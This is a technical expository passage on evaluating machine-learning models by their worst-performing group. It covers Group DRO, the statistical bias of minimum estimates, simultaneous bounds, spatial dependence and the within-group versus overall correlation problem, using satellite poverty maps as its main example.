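*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), by Kearns and colleagues, deals with this second gap. Suppose a cash programme accepts every urban household in the north and every rural household in the south, and nobody else. If the four combinations are equally large, exactly half of the northern, southern, urban and rural households are accepted. A check of those four groups would find perfect equality, although the programme excludes all rural households in the north. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. Their remedy,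 as the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes it, is to require near-equality over a whole class *C* of subgroups that rules on the protected attributes can define:

$$\max_{c \in C}\ |r_c - s_c| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $r_c$ is the share of people in subgroup *c* who get a positive decision, such as acceptance into the programme, $s_c$ is the share among everyone else, and ε is the largest gap allowed. The formula compares acceptance rates, not accuracies, but its maximum over subgroups serves the same purpose as the minimum in a worst-group score.

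The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Eight yes-or-no attributes give 256 complete combinations, or 6,561 if a rule may also leave some attributes out. According to the survey, finding the most badly treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods can often find it. Kearns and colleagues set up a game where an auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation of the fairness requirement and a learner adjusts the classifier in response. In later experiments, they found that common fairness methods often met the requirement for each attribute separately but violated it substantially for combinations of attributes.

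**Groups without labels.** Sometimes the relevant attribute is missing from the data, and the law can be the reason. Duchi and colleagues note that lenders in the United States may not ask loan applicants about race, except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. One response is to estimate the groups. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, worked with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. They clustered the model's internal representations of the training examples separately within each class, and treated every pair of class and cluster as a group.

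In a simulation with four known groups, two of which together made up 10% of the training data, TabPFN had a mean group accuracy of about 66% and a worst-group accuracy of about 31%. Training on the estimated groups reduced the gap. The method depends on the clusters resembling the groups that matter, which one can check only when the true groups are known, as in a simulation. A low score in some cluster is a reason to investigate, but high scores in every cluster are weaker evidence that the model works well for all groups, because it may not represent the feature that distinguishes a group on which it performs poorly.

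Even a complete list of group scores can be hard to interpret. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient groups, points out that the best achievable score can differ between groups. Suppose a model scores 55% in region E and 70% in region D. No model could exceed 57% in E because its images are nearly uninformative, but a better model could reach 85% in D. Someone trying to raise the minimum score would focus only on E, where they could gain 2 points, and neglect D, where they could gain 15. However, 55% is still the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to use the model in E, whatever the reason for it.

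### Training for the worst group

Standard training (ERM) is the natural counterpart of the average score, and Group DRO is the counterpart of the minimum. Sagawa and colleagues write its objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and ℓ for the loss on an example with input *x* and label *y*. For every setting of the parameters, the maximum picks out the group with the highest mean loss, and training looks for the parameters that make this loss as low as possible. The training data must include each example's group, but the finished model does not need to know it.

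Earlier versions of the method trained at each step on whichever group had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. Their algorithm gives every group a weight $q_g$ and changes the weights gradually:

1. Draw a training example, note its group *g*, and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{loss})$, where the step size $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights react.
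3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$.

Suppose the five regions start at a weight of 20% each, with their error rates as the losses. If the model stayed the same, ten updates with a step size of 1 would give region E 72% of the weight, D 16% and A 2%. In standard training, E has 3% of the influence and A has 50%. In practice the model changes, and as its loss in region E falls, E's weight grows more slowly and other regions catch up. Training therefore moves towards a balance in which no group's loss can fall further without raising the loss of another that is just as badly off. The extra calculations add less than 5% to the running time.

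A simpler method, the training counterpart of the equal-weight mean, is to give small groups a larger fixed weight, for example by drawing examples from every group equally often. On Waterbirds it did nearly as well as Group DRO, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4%. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below the 66.4% of standard training and the 77.7% of Group DRO. Groups also differ in how hard they are to learn, which fixed weights based on size can't adapt to. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a small example in which no choice of fixed weights leads to the model with the lowest worst-group loss.

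Group DRO can fail to improve on standard training when a large neural network fits its training data perfectly. The training loss is then near zero in every group, so minimizing the highest group loss no longer favors one model over another. On CelebA, both methods classified virtually every training image correctly in all four groups, and both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit with a strong penalty on large parameter values, worst-group test accuracy rose to 86.7% with Group DRO and fell to 37.8% with standard training.

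Models still tend to do worse on small groups in test data than their training loss suggests. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When $C$ was too large, results improved on the small groups but got worse on the large ones.

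The list of groups does not have to be exact. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick, a related attribute, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Combining these five attributes with hair colour gives 64 groups. A model trained with group DRO on these groups was 78.9% accurate on the worst of the original four groups, not far below the 86.7% reached with the correct list.

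These results come from datasets with a known shortcut and groups defined to expose it. In the comparison on patient groups, no method consistently improved on standard training applied to all the data, and simpler alternatives such as balanced sampling typically outperformed the DRO methods. Some groups were too small for the researchers to measure the models' performance on them precisely.

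## Estimating the worst-group score from limited data

The definitions above treat each group's true score as known, but a test set gives only an estimate from that group's examples. Errors in these estimates tend to cancel in an average over the whole test set. The worst-group score, however, is the lowest estimate, and a group can have the lowest estimate because of an unlucky sample as well as poor performance.

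### Why the lowest estimate is too low on average

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten groups, and each group has 100 test examples. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A_g(1-A_g)}{n_g}}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of test examples in group *g*. Here it is 4 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of ten such estimates lies on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value, so the expected worst-group score is about 74%. With 25 examples per group, the standard error is 8 points and the expected score about 68%. Both figures are normal approximations.

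The true worst-group accuracy is 80% in both cases. The average over the whole test set would also be close to 80%, so the gap of 6 or 12 points between the average and the measured worst-group score would come entirely from noise.

The bias does not depend on the normal distribution. Let $\hat A_g$ be the estimate for group *g*. The lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for any particular group, so its expected value can't be higher than that group's expected value either:

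$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat A_g\right] \ \le\ \min_g \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A_g\right] = \min_g A_g$$

Dividing a fixed test set into more groups increases the bias because the minimum is taken over more estimates and each estimate is based on fewer examples. The table again uses a normal approximation and assumes that 1,000 examples are divided equally among groups that all have a true accuracy of 80%.

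| Groups | Examples per group | Standard error | Expected lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.8 points | 79.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 2.8 points | 76.7% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.0 points | 73.8% |
| 20 | 50 | 5.7 points | 69.4% |

The bias almost disappears when one group is much worse than the others. With nine groups at 90%, one at 60% and 100 examples in each, the weak group will nearly always have the lowest estimate, and its estimate is right on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studied the opposite problem, in which the best-looking option in a randomized experiment tends to look better than it is. In its simulations, the bias was largest with small samples, noisy outcomes and near-ties, and some resampling corrections overshot in those cases. When one option was clearly the best, the uncorrected estimate often had the lowest mean squared error.

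A simple alternative is to find the lowest-scoring group on one half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen group, but that group may not be the true worst one, so the method overestimates worst-group accuracy on average. It also leaves only half the data for the final estimate.

Small groups are more likely to have the lowest estimated score. If nine groups have 1,000 examples each, a tenth has 25, and all have a true accuracy of 80%, the small group will have the lowest estimate about four times in ten. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, lets users exclude groups below a chosen size. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, warn that removing small groups may further marginalize already marginalized people. Listing these groups as too small to score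 at least shows readers where evidence is missing.

### Intervals for a single group

For a group with 80 correct answers out of 100, the usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 72% to 88%. This formula works badly for small groups and for accuracies near 0 or 100%. If a model is right on all 25 examples in a group, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is a single point. The Wilson interval instead calculates the standard error from each possible true accuracy, which gives 87% to 100% for the same result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares methods for small evaluations of language models, found that the Wilson interval and the similar Jeffreys interval had the best balance of width and reliability on simulated right-or-wrong results.

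For a correlation, the standard method is the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the errors become roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Suppose a correlation of 0.45, PovertyMap's worst-group figure, came from 100 independent places. Then *z* is 0.485, with a standard error of 0.102 and a 95% interval from 0.286 to 0.684. Converting back gives an interval for the correlation of about 0.28 to 0.59. The corresponding r-squared values mean the predictions could account for between 8% and 35% of the variation in wealth.

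The minimum of two correlations is also biased downward, though less than the minimum of ten accuracies. If the true correlation were 0.50 in both urban and rural places, and each were estimated from 100 independent places, the lower estimate would average about 0.46.

### Neighbouring places

All these formulas assume independent examples, but nearby villages are not independent. They share soil, roads and markets, so they tend to have similar wealth. Their images can also overlap. With images 6.72 km wide, two villages 3 km apart along an east-west line share about 55% of their image area. If a model overestimates the wealth of one village, it will probably overestimate the wealth of the other.

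Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 100 places were 25 sets of four neighbours, and that all four places in a set had the same wealth and the same prediction. The correlation would still be 0.45, but with only 25 independent observations, the interval would widen to between 0.07 and 0.72. Real neighbours lie between this case and full independence.

For an average score, a standard formula gives the number of independent examples that would be equally informative. If the test data consist of clusters of *m* places, and the correlation between the errors of two places in the same cluster is ρ, then

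$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For example, 100 villages in clusters of five with ρ = 0.5 provide about as much information as 33 independent villages. The standard error of an accuracy estimate of 80% rises from 4 to 6.9 percentage points.

Block resampling accounts for this dependence without a formula. An ordinary bootstrap draws test examples at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recomputes the score. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The block version draws whole districts or map squares instead of single villages, so villages in the same block enter or leave the sample together. The blocks need to be large enough to be nearly independent of each other, but small enough that there are many of them. If a rural group comes from only four countries and errors are similar throughout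 each country, no choice of blocks will produce a reliable interval for new countries.

Dependence between *training* and test places causes a different error, because it raises the score itself. A model tested on a village next to one it was trained on can do well by recognizing the area. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026), a study of Sri Lanka, therefore compared random splits with splits that keep all the small areas of an administrative division on the same side. Adjacent divisions may still be correlated, as the study notes. A stricter test in the study held out one of the nine provinces at a time and trained the model on the other eight.

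*Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) split African neighbourhoods by distance instead of administrative borders. It clustered nearby neighbourhoods and assigned each cluster to one of five test sets, so that no image area appeared in two sets. Chains of close neighbours can make these clusters very large. In Burundi, the first run of the clustering algorithm put almost all the neighbourhoods into one cluster.

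PovertyMap holds out entire countries, which largely prevents this kind of leakage. But the test places within a country are neighbours, so the intervals still need to be wider.

### Averages over several test splits

Researchers often repeat an evaluation on several splits of the data and average the results. For a worst-group score, the order of the two steps matters. Suppose a model has these correlations:

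| | Split 1 | Split 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Rural | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower of the two | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The mean of the lowest scores is 0.45, but the lowest of the mean scores is 0.50. In general, with $\hat A_{g,s}$ for the score of group *g* in split *s* and *S* splits,

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \min_g \hat A_{g,s} \ \le\ \min_g \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \hat A_{g,s}$$

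The reason is the same as for the bias of the minimum. In every split, the lowest score is at most the score of any particular group, so the average of the lowest scores is at most any group's average score. It equals the lowest group average only if the same group is lowest, or tied for lowest, in every split.

The mean of the lowest scores and the lowest of the means can differ because of noise or because the splits really differ. If each split tests different countries, cities may be the harder group in one set of countries and villages in another. The mean of the lowest scores is then a reasonable measure of how badly the model performs on the worse group in a typical set of countries. The lowest of the means gives only the average score of the group that does worst over all the splits together. Publishing the group scores for each split lets readers calculate both.

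*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), a study of how well AI systems serve groups with different preferences, reports taking the highest group error in each run and then averaging these values over 50 random seeds and 100 splits. It notes that the result is not the maximum of the group means it displays.

More splits do not bring as much information as their number suggests, because they reuse the same data. The study uses a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which replaces the usual standard error $S_{\text{split}}/\sqrt{J}$ for *J* splits with

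$$S_{\text{split}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

where $S_{\text{split}}$ is the standard deviation of the scores across splits. With 100 random splits into 80% training and 20% test data, the corrected standard error is about five times the usual one. The correction is approximate, particularly for a score as irregular as a minimum or maximum. To compare two methods, the study first subtracts their scores within each split, since two methods can have overlapping intervals and still differ consistently.

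### Bounds that hold for every group at once

If ten groups each get a separate 95% interval, at least one interval will often miss the true accuracy. Simultaneous 95% intervals have a 95% chance of all containing the true values. They also give a lower bound on the worst-group accuracy, whichever group is the worst, because if every group's true accuracy is above its own lower bound, the lowest true accuracy must be above the lowest of those bounds.

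The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the groups. With ten groups, each interval extends 2.81 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. If the lowest estimate were 74% from 100 examples, and the other groups were the same size, the interval for the worst-group accuracy would run from about 62% to 86%. This interval includes the true accuracy of 80% from the earlier example, but it is too wide to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

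Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use a bootstrap that can give tighter bounds when groups overlap, because overlapping groups tend to have similar errors. For groups above a chosen size, the lower bound has roughly the form

$$\hat A_g - c\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the per-example score. One constant, *c*, serves all the groups. In outline, the method finds it as follows:

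1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement.
2. For each group, compute how far the new score lies above the original one, in units of $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n_g}$.
3. Record the largest of these distances.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and set *c* to the 95th percentile of the recorded distances.

Groups smaller than a chosen size, such as 1% of the data, get wider bounds because the bootstrap is unreliable for them. If the score is bounded and the groups have a simple form, such as intervals or rectangles, the probability that all the bounds hold converges to the stated level as the sample grows.

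In one example, Cherian and Candès studied prediction intervals designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Using 4,000 data points, they bounded the intervals' success rate on 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input at once. With 95% confidence, the rate was at least 80.2% on every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every range of length 2.

In small samples the guarantee is only approximate. In a simulation where the bounds were supposed to all hold in 90% of trials, they did so in 84% with 100 test examples and in 88% with 1,600. Small samples also made the bounds less useful. With 100 examples, the method certified 15% of the groups that truly met a required error level, compared with 74% with 1,600.

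Cherian and Candès use a weaker standard for flagging groups that a model may serve badly, since wrongly flagging a group usually does less harm than wrongly clearing it. They limit the expected share of flags that are false. They applied this method to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using data on 6,781 people and a limit of 10%. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 as having a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average.

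Both methods assume independent test examples. An auditor could draw blocks of villages in the first step, but the published guarantee doesn't cover that version. The theory also deals with averages within groups, so it doesn't apply directly to correlations.

Large samples have the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become detectable. With 100,000 examples per group, a gap of half a percentage point between scores near 80% is statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance. Its method doesn't need a repeated bootstrap, but the auditor must also specify beforehand which direction of difference would be harmful.

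How an auditor treats uncertainty also affects a developer's incentives. If a model passes unless the auditor finds a significant gap, a developer benefits from small samples because few gaps in them are significant. If the lower bound on accuracy must instead exceed a required level, more data usually helps a good model. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports experiments in which fairness measures built on hypothesis tests encouraged developers to gather more data.

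### Noise in the differences between groups

Noise inflates measures of inequality between groups for the same reason that it lowers the minimum. Lum and colleagues examined several such measures, including the gap between the highest and lowest group scores, and found that all were too high on average. For the variance across *K* groups, they derived the exact size of the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{observed variance}\right] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g} \text{SE}_g^2$$

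In the example with ten equal groups and standard errors of 4 points, the true variance is zero, but the observed variance averages 16 squared points. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes this bias. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

An ordinary bootstrap of this corrected variance gives misleading intervals. The original data already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds a second layer that the correction doesn't remove. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much in each bootstrap sample. They simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance:

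| Simulation | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal group sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal group sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal group sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They also applied the method to a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in the true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups. After the double correction, the intervals included zero.

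The method corrects the variance across groups, not the minimum, and it doesn't identify the worst group. It is still a useful check on a worst-group score. If the corrected variance is close to zero, the lowest group may have scored low by chance, although the variance averages over many groups and can hide one that really is bad.

### Sharing information between groups

An estimate of the true variance also makes it possible to adjust each group's score. Let τ² be that variance and $\bar A$ the mean over groups. A standard adjustment, called shrinkage, moves each estimate towards the mean, and moves noisier estimates further:

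$$\tilde A_g = \bar A + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}_g^2}\left(\hat A_g - \bar A\right)$$

If the mean is 80% and τ is 4 points, an estimate of 74% with a standard error of 4 points becomes 77%. This adjustment makes the estimates more accurate on average if the groups resemble one another, but it can also hide the failure a worst-group score should reveal. A small group with a true accuracy of 50% and a standard error of 8 points would receive an adjusted score of 74% on average.

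In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) take a more detailed approach for models that sort people into two classes, such as low and elevated risk of heart disease. They fit a second model, the evaluation model, that describes how the first model's scores depend on the true class, the group and other information. The evaluation model uses data from all groups, so data on older women can inform the estimate for younger women. They then simulate scores from it to estimate each group's false positive rate and other measures.

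Miller and colleagues simulated 5 million people based on US health data, treated them as the whole population, and estimated performance from samples of up to 10,000. In all six settings, at least one evaluation model gave more accurate estimates than calculations from each group's own data. The improvement was largest for small groups. They found a similar pattern using samples of 5,000 from records of 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes.

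The method depends on an adequate evaluation model. When performance depended on combinations of attributes, an evaluation model that left them out did worse than the ordinary estimates, even for some of the larger groups. Miller and colleagues therefore check the model's predictions on held-out data and use the ordinary estimate when the model fits badly. Their intervals were slightly too narrow. The estimates share data, so their errors are correlated, which makes it harder to compare groups.

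National statistics offices face the same problem when they estimate income or unemployment for many small districts. *Conformal confidence intervals with an application to small area estimation* (2026) compared intervals from each area's own sample, intervals from a model of all areas, and conformal intervals, which use the model's errors on held-out areas. The conformal intervals do not require an estimate of each area's sampling variance. The study evaluates how often the intervals contain the true value overall, and a method can do well on this measure while failing more often in a few areas.

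Other methods add data without surveying more places. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes work by Gao and Gronsbell that combines labelled test data with unlabelled data by estimating the missing outcomes. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) generates synthetic test examples and reports a lower worst-case error in subgroup performance estimates than with the real test data alone. Both approaches could appeal to poverty mappers, who have many images and few surveys. But if the same kind of roof indicates a different level of wealth in one region than elsewhere, outcomes estimated from other regions will repeat the model's mistake.

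### Worst-case subpopulations

The worst-case subpopulation score of Li and colleagues has another source of error. It uses a second model to predict the expected loss μ(*Z*), and if those predictions are wrong, inserting them directly into the definition gives a wrong score.

Li and colleagues fit the second model on one part of the data and use it to identify the worst share α in another part. They then add a correction:

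$$\hat W_\alpha = \min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i \max\left(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta,\,0\right)\right\} + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{worst share}}\left(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the actual loss on example *i* and $\hat\mu(Z_i)$ is the predicted loss. The first term is the predicted loss in the worst share, and the second is the average difference there between actual and predicted loss. If the second model predicts an error rate of 34.5% in the worst tenth of villages but the actual rate there is 31%, the correction is −3.5 points and the estimate is 31%. As with splitting the test set in two, one part of the data is used to select the bad group and another to measure it. The parts then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of the results.

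The method gives valid large-sample intervals even if the second model improves fairly slowly as data accumulate. The examples must be independent, and the expected loss must vary continuously around the cut-off for the worst share. Five regions with five fixed error rates do not meet the continuity condition, so the method is better suited to attributes such as age or location. The loss is also harder to estimate for small subpopulations because the error bounds grow in proportion to 1/α.

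### Choosing a model by its worst group

Developers train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test data. Choosing by the average score can undo much of the benefit of a training method meant to raise the worst-group score. *Just Train Twice* (2021) presents a method that needs no group labels in training because it gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong. But its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA fell sharply when the settings were chosen by average validation accuracy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that every method it compared did worse when settings were chosen this way.

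Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation set. The set may not need to be large. *Just Train Twice* kept worst-group accuracy high with a validation set a twentieth of the usual size. A small set gives a noisy estimate, which is enough to choose between settings whose scores differ widely but not between those whose scores are close.

Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy is lost by using worst-class accuracy to decide when to stop training if there are no group labels. On six datasets, they compared several stopping rules against the stopping point with the highest worst-group test accuracy. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points on average, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0. The two rules differed most on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where the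 losses were 0.4 and 30.9 points respectively. On MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs, the losses were 1.5 and 1.9 points.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) creates substitute groups from the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. Each combination of true label and biased prediction is a group, so examples on which the shortcut fails are scored separately. The method works only if the biased classifier relies on the shortcut that matters.

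Even with full group labels, researchers must choose which data to validate on when the test countries are unseen. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) used three validation rules on PovertyMap and other datasets: the average score on data like the training data, the lowest score across training environments, and the score on shifted data. Results under different rules are not directly comparable, because the last rule uses information about the shift that the others don't use.

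Choosing the model with the highest worst-group validation score biases that score upward. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten groups, with 100 validation examples per group. A typical model's worst-group score would be about 74%, but the highest of the 20 would be about 78% if the models' errors were independent. Models' errors on the same examples are usually correlated, which reduces the difference. In this example, the winning score is still below 80% because taking the minimum over groups lowers it more than choosing the best model raises it. If one group were clearly the worst, taking the minimum would add little bias and the winning score would be too high. Scoring the chosen model on a test set that wasn't used to choose it removes the selection bias, but not the bias from taking the minimum.

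*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) includes a stopping rule that allows for noise. The rule stops adding rounds of training only when the estimated worst-group accuracy falls more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far. At 80% accuracy with 100 examples in the worst group, that is a fall of 7.8 percentage points. The rule avoids stopping because of chance variation, but it also misses real declines when groups are small.

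### Reporting a worst-group score

Tan and colleagues argue that a poverty map's overall performance is not enough for targeting aid unless the local estimates come with measures of uncertainty, because small errors can decide whether an area is selected. A report of a worst-group score needs similar information:

1. Fix the list of groups, the score and any minimum group size before examining the results. Name the groups that are too small to score.
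2. For each group, give the score, the number of examples and an interval. For places, also give the number of separate areas they come from, and resample by area.
3. Give the lowest score, the group it belongs to, and a lower bound that holds for all groups at once.
4. If there are several splits, give each group's score in each split and state whether the minimum came before or after averaging.
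5. State which score and which data determined the choice of model, and calculate the final scores on other data.
6. When comparing two models, give an interval for the difference between them on the same examples or splits.

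## Why the correlation over all places can exceed the correlation within each group

The correlation over all places can be far higher than the correlation within every group, whereas overall accuracy always lies between the lowest and highest group accuracy. Suppose three rural villages have a true wealth of 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 2, 1 and 2. Three urban neighbourhoods have a true wealth of 7, 8 and 9, and the model predicts 8, 7 and 8. The correlation is zero within each group. Over all six places it is 0.95, because the model separates urban from rural places and the gap between the two groups is much larger than the differences within them.

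### Splitting the covariance

The correlation between predictions and true values is their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the square root of the product of their variances. The covariance and both variances each have a part that comes from differences within groups and a part that comes from differences between group means.

To see this, write a place's deviation from the overall mean as its deviation from its group's mean plus the group mean's deviation from the overall mean. In the average product, the mixed terms cancel, because deviations from a group's own mean add up to zero. With *p* for predictions, *y* for true wealth and $q_g$ for the share of places in group *g*, this leaves

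$$\text{Cov}(p,y) = \sum_g q_g\,\text{Cov}_g(p,y) \;+\; \sum_g q_g(\bar p_g-\bar p)(\bar y_g-\bar y)$$

The first sum is the part within groups and the second is the part between them. The variances of *p* and *y* split in the same way, with *p* in place of *y* for the variance of *p*, and *y* in place of *p* for the variance of *y*.

This split is standard in statistics. The next formula is a derivation made for this text. It covers the simplest case, with equal numbers of urban and rural places and the same within-group correlation *r* in both. The standard deviation within each group is $s_p$ for predictions and $s_y$ for true wealth. Let *m* be half the gap between the two groups' mean predictions, and *d* half the gap between their mean true wealth. Urban places then lie on average *m* above the overall mean prediction and rural places *m* below it, so the part between groups is *md*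 for the covariance, *m*² for the variance of predictions and *d*² for the variance of wealth. The covariance within groups is $r s_p s_y$. The overall correlation *R* is therefore

$$R = \frac{r\,s_p s_y + m d}{\sqrt{(s_p^2+m^2)(s_y^2+d^2)}}$$

If $s_y = 1$ and *d* = 1.2, the mean wealth of urban places is 2.4 within-group standard deviations above that of rural places. For a model with $s_p = 0.5$, *m* = 1 and a within-group correlation of *r* = 0.5, the numerator is 0.25 + 1.2 = 1.45, the denominator is √(1.25 × 2.44) = 1.75, and the overall correlation is 0.83. The gap between urban and rural places contributes 1.2 of the 1.45 in the numerator.

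The overall correlation can also be lower than the correlation within each group. If a model had *r* = 0.8 in both the urban and rural groups but the same mean prediction for each (*m* = 0), the overall correlation would be 0.51. This could happen in a new country where the features that distinguish rich from poor villages still work but the usual signs of a town do not.

The overall correlation also depends on the mix of urban and rural places. If the urban share is *q*, the between-group part of the covariance is *q*(1 − *q*) times the product of the two full gaps, 2*m* and 2*d*. This part is largest when the groups are equal in size, so the same model can have different overall correlations in two samples just because their urban shares differ.

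### A model that uses only the urban-rural difference

Now take a model that recognizes whether a place is urban and predicts one value for all urban places and a lower one for all rural places. Within a group, its predictions don't vary, so the correlation there is undefined. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to each prediction makes the within-group correlation zero. With *r* = 0 and $s_p$ close to zero, *m* cancels out of the formula:

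$$R \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{s_y^2+d^2}} = \frac{1.2}{\sqrt{2.44}} \approx 0.77$$

This model cannot rank villages against each other, yet its overall correlation is only 0.06 lower than that of the model with a correlation of 0.5 within each group.

Rank correlation has the same problem. If wealth is normally distributed within each group, the model's overall rank correlation is still about 0.68. The model picks the richer of one urban and one rural place about 96% of the time, but it picks the richer of two rural places only half the time, which is no better than chance. A model with a within-group correlation of 0.5 would be right about two-thirds of the time for two places in the same group, if predictions and wealth are jointly normal.

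The harm this does depends on the decision. Suppose a programme aims to reach the poorest fifth of all places, about 99% of which are rural in this example. Using the model would amount to picking rural places at random, and about 40% of the picks would be correct, twice the rate of a lottery over all places. If the programme instead covered only rural places and aimed to reach the poorest fifth of them, 20% of the picks would be correct, the same as in a lottery.

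For a well-calibrated model, the relation between the two correlations is simpler. Suppose that, within each group, places with the same prediction have a mean true wealth equal to that prediction. Then *m* = *d* and $s_p = r s_y$, and the formula becomes

$$R^2 = B + (1-B)\,r^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad B = \frac{d^2}{s_y^2+d^2}$$

Here *B* is the share of the variance in true wealth that lies between the groups. The model explains all of that share by predicting the group means correctly. How well it ranks places within groups affects only the rest.

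| Within-group correlation | Overall, *d* = 0 | Overall, *d* = 0.5 | Overall, *d* = 1.2 | Overall, *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In the column for *d* = 1.2, raising the within-group correlation from 0 to 0.25 adds less than 0.02 to the overall correlation. Random variation between test splits could easily hide a difference that small. A calibrated model would produce figures like PovertyMap's 0.78 and 0.45 if, for example, it had a correlation of 0.45 in both groups and about half the variance in wealth lay between the two groups.

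A gap of this size is realistic. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, found that the correlation between wealth and a label marking each place as urban or rural was 0.77 in Colombia and Peru and 0.76 in Honduras. The label alone would therefore do about as well in those countries as in the example. In the United States, where the measure was household income, the correlation was 0.28. An overall correlation of 0.77 in the United States is therefore much better evidence that a model can rank places within groups than the same correlation in Peru.

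The same reasoning applies inside a group. Suppose a test set's rural places come equally from two countries whose mean rural wealth differs by one within-country standard deviation, which is the case *d* = 0.5 with countries as the groups. A model that only distinguished the two countries would have a correlation of 0.45 among rural places, although it could not rank two villages in the same country. A rural correlation over several countries therefore doesn't show how well a model would guide a programme within one country.

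### Correlations between areas and between people

Sociologists faced a version of this problem when they had statistics for areas but wanted to learn about individuals. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, compared correlations across areas with correlations across individuals, using 1930 US census data on about 97 million people aged 10 or over.

| Correlation between | Individuals | 48 states | 9 divisions |
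|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

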